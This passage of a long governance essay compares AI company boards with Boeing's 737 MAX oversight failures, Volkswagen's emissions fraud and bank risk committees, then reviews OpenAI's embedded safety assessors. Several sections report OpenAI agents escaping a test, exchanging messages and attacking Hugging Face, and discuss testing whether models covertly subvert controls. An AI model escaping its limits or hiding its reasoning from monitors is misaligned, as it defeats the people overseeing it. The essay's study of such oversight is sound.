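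Anthropic's answer to this is its trust, which has its own weakness. Legal scholars whose work Fortune (2026) described warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars fear that people with such powers may hurt investors and also defeat their own purpose. Anthropic's trustees could do so by halting a careful company while a careless one took the lead, and nobody could easily vote them out.

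Even so, unelected trustees seem less dangerous than founders whom no one can correct. If the trustees are too cautious, Anthropic would lose money and perhaps its lead, but the failsafe gives shareholders some way to respond. Founders who are not cautious enough could do much greater harm to everyone, and their opponents on the board are currently one vote short.

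## Boeing's board, the 737 MAX and the legal duty to monitor

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed very little about what their directors hear. Outsiders know much more about what Boeing's directors heard, because shareholders sued them after two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. The shareholders obtained more than 44,100 internal documents. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the biggest disputes about how American companies are run, let most of the claim against the directors proceed. Its opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), describes, with dates, what the directors received and discussed.

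Delaware judges take a plaintiff's specific allegations as true at that stage, and the case never reached trial, so Zurn's opinion is not a finding of fact. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had ruled on a partial record. But much of her account comes from Boeing's own minutes, emails and presentations. She also considered the 88 exhibits the defendants submitted and found that they supported the plaintiffs.

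### A board without safety reports

Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus. The plane's larger engines tended to tip its nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, a type that birds, lightning or freezing weather could disrupt. When the board approved the plane in August 2011, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. The directors asked about schedules and customers' contracts, then left the remaining decisions to the chief executive.

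Boeing's board had five committees, but none was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. It never addressed the MAX's safety between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. Managers' regular reports to the board contained no safety information. Several airlines, including Southwest and Delta, did have safety committees or similar controls on their boards.

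Employees had no route to the directors either. Mid-level managers ran Boeing's main channel for safety concerns, and it had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018 an engineer who managed part of the 737 factory wrote that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing plane. He told a superior that he had seen the military shut down larger operations over much smaller safety problems. "The military isn't a profit making organization," the superior replied. Boeing's analysts had worked out that MCAS could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

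Boeing therefore met the first of the five conditions, because people inside the company saw warning signs, but failed the second, because none of the employees' complaints reached the board. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, senior managers went around the chief executive to the board.

### Nineteen weeks between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, soon estimated that without a fix MCAS would cause a fatal crash about once every two to three years. Boeing's own assessment reached a similar conclusion, but Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, gave the directors a different account.

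| Date | What the directors received or did |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2018 | Muilenburg sends his first email about the crash. It is half a page long, calls the MAX safe and does not mention MCAS. |
| 13 November | The Wall Street Journal has reported that Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS. Muilenburg tells the directors that this is false. |
| 23 November | The directors hold their first call about the crash. Attendance is optional and nobody keeps minutes. |
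| 16–17 December | At a regular meeting, the board sets aside five minutes for a legal memo that covers the crash among other matters. |
| 24–25 February 2019 | The board puts off any investigation of its own, at least until regulators finish theirs. |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board. |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the MAX. Only then does the board discuss whether Boeing should ground it. |

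The crash was widely reported, so the directors did not need a reporting system to learn of it. In these months they mostly failed to understand and to act, the third and fourth conditions. In their defense, Muilenburg's notes for the November call explained MCAS and included the FAA head's view that the plane was safe. A director who accepted this was trusting a regulator as well as the chief executive. But nobody on the board seems to have asked what Boeing's own risk assessment had found. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash.

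### What the law asks of directors

Delaware's duty of oversight is usually named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) sets out its two parts. Directors must try to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and they must not consciously ignore its warnings. To prove a breach of either part, a plaintiff must show bad faith, not just gross negligence. Bad faith means roughly that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

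Such suits rarely succeed, mainly because of that standard. They are also hard to bring because the claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must normally show, before they can question anyone under oath, that most of the board is too exposed to decide fairly whether to sue. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Courts were reluctant to entertain these claims for more than two decades afterwards, according to ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*. An $8 billion claim by Meta's shareholders reached trial in July 2025, perhaps the first against a director of a public company to do so, as Yehonatan Shiman noted on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page.

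*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty stricter for a company's most important risks. An ice cream company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. Its board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that makes food. The court did not accept routine compliance with food regulations as a substitute for board oversight.

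Zurn found the allegations against Boeing "remarkably similar". She also found evidence of bad faith in the directors' own words. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins suggested devoting a whole meeting to quality. He added that every board meeting at Medtronic had begun with product safety. He and Boeing's lead director had both served on that board, so they evidently knew that a board could regularly review safety. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that in September 2025 the court largely allowed a similar suit to proceed over drug-safety compliance at the pharmaceutical company Teligent.

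Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million and a set of reforms. The money went to Boeing, because in this kind of suit the law treats the company as the victim, and the families of the dead had to seek compensation separately. Boeing had estimated its costs from the crashes at more than $22 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of them.

### A safety committee and four missing bolts

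Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. To prepare for it, a temporary committee had held eighteen fact-finding sessions, more than half of them with only one director present. The settlement added stronger requirements, including at least three directors with relevant expertise and a chair who was not the chief executive.

The new system fixed nearly everything Zurn had criticised. From January 2022 to July 2024 the committee met at least 23 times, about once every six weeks, and the full board discussed safety at each of its meetings. Managers had to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. Employees could raise concerns through a confidential channel, and directors received regular updates on how it was working.

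Then, on 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries and the plane landed safely. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair a supplier's defective rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job was experienced in opening door plugs, and the workers did not record the removal or have their work inspected. Federal investigators called the production failures systemic.

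Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed the case in August 2026. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, held that the reports the directors received described general risks that managers were working on. Many of the reports had nothing to do with the missing bolts. The plaintiffs took 95 pages to list reports as red flags, and she worried that their theory would make thorough reporting evidence of disloyalty. She was surely right that directors shouldn't face more liability for requesting more information.

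Oversight that satisfies a court may still fall well short of what safety requires. The directors knew about inexperienced workers, defective parts from the supplier and weak record-keeping, all of which contributed to the accident, but they had no way to see these problems combining on one aircraft. They also heard for two years about workers who wrongly certified steps as complete, and the 2023 report said that Boeing's efforts had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". If the directors responded mainly by reading the next update, the fourth condition was weak even though the reporting system worked.

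Nobody knows how many other accidents the committee prevented, so one accident doesn't show that it was useless. It also responded faster than the full board had. The directors took 25 days to hold an optional call after the Lion Air crash, while the committee met within a day of the door-plug failure and some of its members joined a factory inspection that month. A safety committee is worth having, but Boeing's did not by itself stop a dangerous plane from leaving the factory. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can expect similar trouble if its members receive summaries that describe every risk as being managed.

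### Legal risk or business judgement?

Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over business risks, but directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, so it is an open question whether an AI catastrophe would count as a business risk or a legal compliance risk.

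The argument for a legal duty starts with *Marchand*, which treated food safety as critical to an ice cream company. By the same reasoning, keeping control of its models must be critical to an AI company that has warned its own investors of existential risk. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* similarly argues that boards of companies that use self-improving AI are already exposed to oversight claims.

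However, the ice cream company and Boeing both worked under detailed safety rules, which gave their directors something definite to monitor. Rules in areas such as accounting give directors a fair idea of the minimum they must do, as Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out, while AI law is much patchier. In the door-plug opinion, Zurn cites a 2022 decision in which another judge could imagine liability for business risk alone only in "an extreme hypothetical". Human extinction would be an extreme harm, but the test is whether the directors acted in bad faith, however large the harm. Directors who studied a 4% chance of catastrophe and sincerely judged it worth taking would probably not be liable.

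New AI safety statutes make part of this risk a matter of legal compliance. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If managers ignore the framework, the company is breaking the law, and directors who know about it and do nothing lose the protection of business judgement. Directors therefore have good reason to ask whether the company is following its own rules, but less reason to ask whether the rules are any good, since the company writes them. OpenAI's framework under the California law barely covers internal tests like those that led to the Hugging Face attack.

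That attack may matter more to OpenAI's directors than any statute. Under the door-plug ruling, a red flag has to resemble the disaster that follows, and a report about lost tools did not resemble missing bolts. But one escape by agents from a test closely resembles another. California has now alleged in court that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, so the directors can hardly claim they weren't warned. If they did nothing and a worse escape followed, shareholders would have a plausible claim. However, OpenAI has paused training and added safeguards, and in Delaware an honest attempt to fix the problem usually defeats such a claim, even if the attempt fails.

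Public benefit corporation status has limited legal effect. It helps a plaintiff argue that safety is central to the company, and it protects directors who give up profit for caution. But the public cannot sue under Delaware's statute. Only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The OpenAI Foundation holds far more than 2% of OpenAI Group, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board and would be suing themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are more likely to act.

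### Making safety committees compulsory

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee, modeled on the audit committee. This would settle part of this uncertainty. Federal rules for public companies cover audit committees in detail, including their members' independence and financial expertise, and these committees also handle employees' complaints about accounting. Fan and Nguyen did not expect federal AI safety rules soon, and they took the departure of so many safety researchers from OpenAI as a sign that its unusual structure had not worked.

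A rule like this would have helped at Boeing before 2018, when the board had no committee, reports or complaint channel for safety. It would also cover private companies, which stock-exchange rules don't. But OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, and a law for start-ups would miss Alphabet and Meta. A company could also avoid the rule by incorporating in another state. xAI's parent, SpaceX, left Delaware for Texas in 2024.

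The door-plug case also suggests that directors get strong legal protection from a committee that meets regularly and keeps good minutes, whether or not it makes the product safer. A statute would therefore do more good if it specified what the committee must have, such as its own technical staff, direct access for employees and notice within hours when a model escapes its limits. Legislators would find those details harder to write than a requirement to have a committee, and companies would resist them more.

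### Suing after a catastrophe

Liability deters people by threatening them with damages, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives directors almost no reason to prevent such an outcome beyond their wish to stay alive. Even a disaster with many survivors could cost far more than the company and its directors own, and directors usually have insurance for claims of this kind.

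Courts can still punish earlier neglect under the duty of oversight. Boeing's directors went without safety reports for years before anyone died, and a suit after a small accident would have exposed the same gaps as a suit after two large ones. The shareholders obtained the board's papers before they filed their complaint. Directors who know that outsiders may read their minutes have some reason to put safety on the agenda now.

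This reply is sound, but it works only if a smaller accident happens first. Shareholders sue over losses to the company, so they have little to claim for neglect that has not yet caused a loss. They also profit from fast development until something goes wrong, which makes them poorly suited to protecting everyone else's safety. The Hugging Face attack is the sort of event that could lead to a suit, because it hurt OpenAI while doing limited harm to others. If a developer's first serious failure were catastrophic enough to be its last, shareholders would never get to sue.

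### Planes and models

Boeing is in some ways an easy case for board oversight. Engineers at the company understood the information that could have saved the second plane. They knew that one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and the FAA could use that to estimate how many crashes to expect. Employees at an AI company may see a model behave strangely without knowing why, and they have no comparable estimate of the danger. Better reporting would help an AI company's board less, because employees would know less about the problems they reported.

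Boeing also had a regulator, the FAA, that could ground its planes and did so when Boeing's directors had not. The FAA was far from a perfect safeguard, since Boeing's pilots had misled it about MCAS, but AI developers have no close equivalent. A plane crash is also public within hours and leaves a flight recorder. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack ended, and a model better at hiding might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

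The largest difference between Boeing's case and frontier AI is how much a first failure can destroy. The Lion Air crash killed everyone on board, but others could still investigate it. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX for twenty months, until November 2020, while Boeing corrected the software and revised the pilot training.

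## Whether a larger or more varied board would catch more

Boeing's board had about a dozen directors in 2018, roughly twice as many as OpenAI's had in 2023 or Anthropic's has now, and it still missed the danger. People still often suggest larger boards for AI companies. When OpenAI was down to three directors after Altman's return, Patricia Lenkov, the recruiter, told MacLellan that this was too few because a board needs several voices to raise counterpoints and guard against groupthink. Each extra director does add a chance that somebody asks the right question, but how much that helps depends on how many directors must agree before the board acts and whether the new ones know anything the old ones don't.

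### Six directors or twelve

Suppose a model is dangerous and the board has the evidence. Assume that each director independently has a 30% chance of recognising the danger. Nobody has measured this figure, and the other inputs below are also assumptions, but they show how the parts of the problem affect one another.

If each of six directors independently has a 30% chance of recognising the danger, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But if halting the model takes a majority, at least four must recognise it, and the chance of that is only 7%. With twelve directors, the chance that at least one recognises the danger rises to 99%, but the chance that a majority of at least seven do falls to 4%.

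Directors also talk to one another, so a director who sees the danger may persuade the rest. The real figure for a board of six would be between 7% and 88%, depending mostly on how well the others listen.

These figures assume that the warning reaches the board. If it does so only half the time, every figure halves, and the chance that at least one of six directors recognises the danger falls to 44%. Doubling the board raises that chance to 49%, while keeping six directors and getting the warning to them 90% of the time raises it to 79%. A company willing to make only limited reforms should therefore fix its reporting before it adds directors.

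A board could make use of a lone dissenter by letting any director halt a model without the others' agreement. But directors may also object to safe models. The table compares the single-director rule with two stricter ones, assuming that each director has a 5% chance of objecting to a safe model and, as before, that the evidence reaches every director and each judges it separately.

| Directors needed to halt a model | Six directors: dangerous model halted | Six directors: safe model halted | Twelve directors: dangerous model halted | Twelve directors: safe model halted |
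|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 26% | 99% | 46% |
| Two | 58% | 3% | 91% | 12% |
| A majority | 7% | Under 0.1% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

If any one director could veto a model, a board of six would wrongly stop about one safe model in four, and a board of twelve nearly one in two. A company with this rule would soon change it or ignore it. A board of twelve that needed two objections to stop a model would stop slightly more dangerous models than a board of six with single vetoes, and fewer than half as many safe ones. This is the best arithmetical argument for a larger board, but it depends heavily on the directors making different mistakes.

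### When directors make the same mistake

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a larger group decides better. His jury theorem assumes that members vote on a question with a right answer, are equally likely to be right and make independent errors. If each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more reliable than any one member, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. When members are right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 71% of the time with seven members and 77% with thirteen. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse, which is why the majority figures above fall from 7% to 4%.

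The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect good decisions from a large board of people who don't understand AI. But even a well-informed board may not satisfy its assumption about errors. Directors who trained in the same field tend to overlook the same things, and directors who all profit from a launch have the same incentive to believe it is safe. Most importantly, directors usually read the same papers, so if managers have left out a bad test result, a board of twelve is as likely to miss it as a board of six.

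If the directors in the example always made the same judgement, a board of any size would recognise the danger 30% of the time. If they made the same judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance that at least one recognised it would be 59% for six directors and 64% for twelve, so doubling the board would add only five percentage points.

Giving directors different information helps only if they share it. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" experiments, in which the right answer becomes clear only when group members combine facts that each holds alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three jurors who all know the same two facts pointing to a suspect's guilt, and who each also know a different fact pointing to his innocence. Each juror alone has two facts for guilt and one for innocence, and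 would convict. Together they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt, so they should acquit, but they can see this only if each juror mentions the fact the others don't know.

Groups are bad at pooling information that is split among their members. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this problem and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew, but they did not necessarily bring out more of the facts that only one member held. Paying people doesn't seem to fix this either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing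 the best candidate, and their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

The participants in these experiments are usually strangers with an artificial task, while a board can call witnesses and meet again next week. But something similar happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when what one team had seen never reached the people who restarted the tests. Varied directors would need a routine for sharing facts that the others don't know, such as having each one report separately before anyone gives an opinion.

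Appointing someone to argue against the favoured option also helps. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. Such conflict could make a decision harder to carry out. That is a real drawback for a board that struggles to uphold its decisions, though a smaller one than missing the danger.

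### What studies of board size measure

Research on larger boards has produced mixed results. Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996) compared board size with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, at 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Q, even after he allowed for company size, industry and growth prospects. They also gave chief executives stronger incentives through pay and the threat of dismissal. In his working paper, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (1994), value fell as board size rose from four to ten directors, then levelled off. The final article, however, found no consistent pattern for the very smallest boards.

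Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, argued that the relation between board size and company value depends on how complex the company is. Value fell as boards grew in simple companies but rose in complex ones, which need more advice, and the number of outside directors accounted for the difference. They also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research do better with a higher share of insiders, whose knowledge outsiders can't easily replace. An AI developer is both complex and research-heavy, so the findings would support a larger board that still includes several insiders.

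A more recent study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025), separates types of complexity. Loughran, McDonald and Yang counted uses of 53 words such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives" in more than 75,000 company-years of annual reports from 1995 to 2022. Larger boards were associated with higher company value where the complexity called for broad advice, as in accounting or company structure, but with lower value where it was financial. The researchers think financially complex companies need focused monitoring instead. They didn't measure technical danger. A secret test result that only specialists can read seems closer to financial complexity, which would favour a small expert committee over a large board.

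None of these comparisons proves that size caused the difference, because companies choose their own boards and a company in trouble may add directors. German law provides a better test. Since 1976 it has required most companies with more than 10,000 employees in Germany to have at least 16 supervisory directors, while slightly smaller ones need only 12. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compared companies just above and below that threshold. Those above it had a return on assets 2 to 3 percentage points lower and a Tobin's Q about 0.20 lower. Comparing companies before and after the law took effect also showed lower returns. The main sample had only 67 companies, so the estimates are rough, and going from 12 directors to 16 may have a different effect from going from six to 12.

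The German study found no sign that large boards replaced chief executives less often. Yermack disagrees, at least about American companies. In an excerpt in NYU Stern's *Prof. David Yermack on the connection between a company's success* (2014), he says small boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive who performs poorly. This may be the most relevant disagreement in the research for an AI company, since a board unwilling to remove its chief executive will probably struggle to overrule them.

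But firm value is a poor stand-in for extinction risk. Investors would normally value a company less if its board cancelled a profitable model, even if the cancellation saved a great many lives. Lower returns at a company with a larger board could mean that the directors were indecisive or that they were careful, and Tobin's Q doesn't show which. The studies are better evidence of how boards work as groups. If extra directors leave the hard questions to one another at a carmaker, they will probably do the same at an AI company.

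### Expertise and compulsory committees

Banks offer a closer comparison, because their directors also worry about rare, very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the 74 largest listed American bank groups on how seriously they took risk management. The score reflected whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis and had fewer bad loans during it. From 2000 to 2008, a score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk (the bank's average loss on the stock market's worst days) 0.62 standard deviations lower. The paper's final version, from 2013, found a relationship in the same direction from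 1995 to 2010.

Cautious banks may have chosen both safer loans and stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out statistically, but a later change in the law allowed a cleaner test of one part of their score. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared those the law forced to change with those that had already complied. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but the new committees made no measurable difference. The paper also found weak evidence that new chief risk officers increased risk. Stulz and Tompkins likewise found that setting up a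 board risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average.

The two sets of results are reasonably consistent, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk managers were, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the required committee and officer existed. A bank can meet the requirement with directors who lack the knowledge to catch a serious problem. It may even take more risk because it has someone in charge of risk, an effect that other researchers have called moral licensing. A law requiring AI companies to set up safety committees, as Fan and Nguyen propose, could easily have the same weakness.

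Expert directors may also accept more risk. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), whom Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. People who understand a product well may be more confident that they can handle it, or may come from an industry where everyone sells it. An AI company that recruits only people who have spent their careers building large models could end up with directors who understand everything they are shown and think the usual risks are normal. It would be wise to include an expert who is willing to slow down, as Christiano is at OpenAI.

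Bank losses are only a rough guide to catastrophe. The worst 5% of trading days amount to about a dozen a year, which gave researchers plenty of data, but they have no comparable record for a loss of control over AI. A committee that reduces ordinary accidents might also do nothing to prevent a catastrophic one.

### Volkswagen's twenty directors

Volkswagen had one of the most varied boards of any large company while its engineers cheated on emissions tests. From about 2006 they developed software that detected when a diesel car was in a laboratory test and turned its pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars by September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation.

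In Germany, a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. A company of Volkswagen's size must have 20 supervisory directors, ten for the shareholders and ten for the employees. Jenter and colleagues explain that the employees' ten are seven workers and three union representatives, and that the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. The state of Lower Saxony, which held a fifth of the votes, had two of Volkswagen's shareholder seats. The founding families and Qatar, another large investor, also had seats. The board could examine any company document.

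No director is known to have exposed the fraud. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the board until April 2015, later told prosecutors that he had heard about possible cheating early that year and had told several fellow directors, including the state's premier. They denied his account. If it is true, directors were warned and failed to act, but by then the cheating had gone on for years.

Outsiders found the problem with fairly simple equipment. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of diesel cars with on-board instruments while driving on ordinary roads, and published the results in 2014. American regulators then pressed Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted what it had done.

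Volkswagen's directors wanted different things, but most of them benefited from selling more diesel cars. The families earned dividends, the workers kept their jobs, and Lower Saxony benefited from both the dividends and the jobs. The directors also depended on the company for nearly everything they knew about its engines. Even worker directors hear only what colleagues choose to tell them, and engineers who were breaking the law had strong reason to keep quiet.

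That last point makes worker seats more promising at an AI company than Volkswagen's experience suggests. The OpenAI team that noticed agents exchanging messages in May 2026 had no crime to hide. If staff had elected a director, the team could have told that director the same day without going through the chief executive. An elected director could also tell the rest of the board whether a reassuring summary matched what people in the lab were saying.

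Critics of worker seats point to their cost for investors. Petry (2018), in *Mandatory Worker Representation on the Board and Its Effect on Shareholder Wealth*, found that news about the 1976 German law reduced the value of companies certain to be covered by it by up to 1.5%. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of a useful warning about a model that could kill millions of people, though Petry didn't measure whether worker directors improve safety.

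A more serious objection is that AI employees are often shareholders, as many of OpenAI's were when they backed Altman in 2023, so their director might want a profitable launch as much as any investor. A director chosen by the safety teams alone would have more relevant knowledge and be less eager to launch, but other staff might see the seat as belonging to one faction. Members of the public would have less money at stake than employees but would usually know less about the models.

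### Which changes help where

A board's make-up has little effect on the first of the five conditions, because employees have to run the tests and read the logs, though an expert director can ask why nobody has run a particular test. For the second condition, a director whom employees trust or a head of safety who reports directly to the board seems better than several more outsiders who receive the same papers. One study that Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board gave shareholders better returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference.

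Expertise should help most with the third condition. If each of six directors had a 60% chance of recognising the danger instead of 30%, a majority would recognise it 54% of the time, up from 7%. Real directors would share some mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller, but still much larger than the gain from any plausible increase in board size. A second expert with a different background can also challenge the first, as Christiano now can on OpenAI's safety committee.

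A large group finds it harder to act, and under majority rule much of what a few well-informed members notice goes unused. A board could let any two directors impose a short pause, perhaps a week, and require a majority to extend it. Under the earlier assumptions, six directors would then pause 58% of dangerous models and only 3% of safe ones. A week would give directors time to question the engineers, and a false alarm would do little harm. But a week might be too short to settle whether a model is dangerous, and the two directors would still have to persuade the others to extend the pause.

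The size of the board hardly matters for the fifth condition. In 2023, a board of twelve could not have run OpenAI without its staff any better than the actual board of six could. But an employee director who voted for a halt might help by explaining the reasons to colleagues before the chief executive or a rival company could win them over.

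## Outside assessors, audits and public disclosure

Adding directors does little good if they all read the same papers from the same managers. An outside assessor is a person or organisation that examines a developer's models or safeguards without working for the developer. Such an assessor can give a board information that managers did not select or write. OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, that four research organisations would work inside the company as embedded assessors.

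OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reports that a 2024 review by the company's safety committee, which can delay releases, led it to seek more outside testers. But across the industry, outsiders often saw a model only when it was nearly ready for sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Late tests also can't reveal whether a company's monitors cover everything its staff do with a model.

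### Four assessors inside OpenAI

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR is examining reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details |
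| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, plus training, test and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
| Transluce, an AI research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests, results and approved staff | Findings, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
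| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to the catastrophic risk that worries Christiano. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If OpenAI can't detect such reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use is weak evidence that there were none.

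Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For a board, that may be the most useful thing an outsider could check. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as its example, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal. The assessments therefore seem unlikely to cover the weeks between the first sighting of the agents' messages in May and the restart of testing on 7 July.

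### Access on OpenAI's terms

Altman had promised more in September, when he pledged that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". But none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging tool employees use to discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to staff.

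Even Apollo's researchers can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance, though they may suggest names. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who thinks managers are hiding a bad test result is unlikely to tell an assessor under those terms, even though a board would want the assessor to hear from that engineer.

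OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also has a decent reason for some caution, because METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported. But Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. He has a grievance, but he also knows the subject well, having been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

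OpenAI seems to decide most disputes. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

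Apollo complained publicly within three weeks. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", and Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result (both reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation. A member of OpenAI's technical staff replied that the "part" was the full training run of a frontier model (Elbadil, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق*, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate. A full training run is a great deal of material, but it can't show how a model behaves once OpenAI's staff start using it, which Apollo also set out to examine.

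The public therefore heard about a dispute over scope before any findings. Disclosing the dispute is better than silence because readers of Apollo's reports will know what to discount, but the right to complain doesn't give Apollo the records it wants.

It is also unclear whether any of the four will report to the SSC or to either of OpenAI's boards. If the findings go to managers first, the directors will depend on those managers to pass them on, as they did in 2023. OpenAI could fix this quickly by having every assessor send its full report to Kolter the same day the company receives it.

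### METR's wider access at Anthropic

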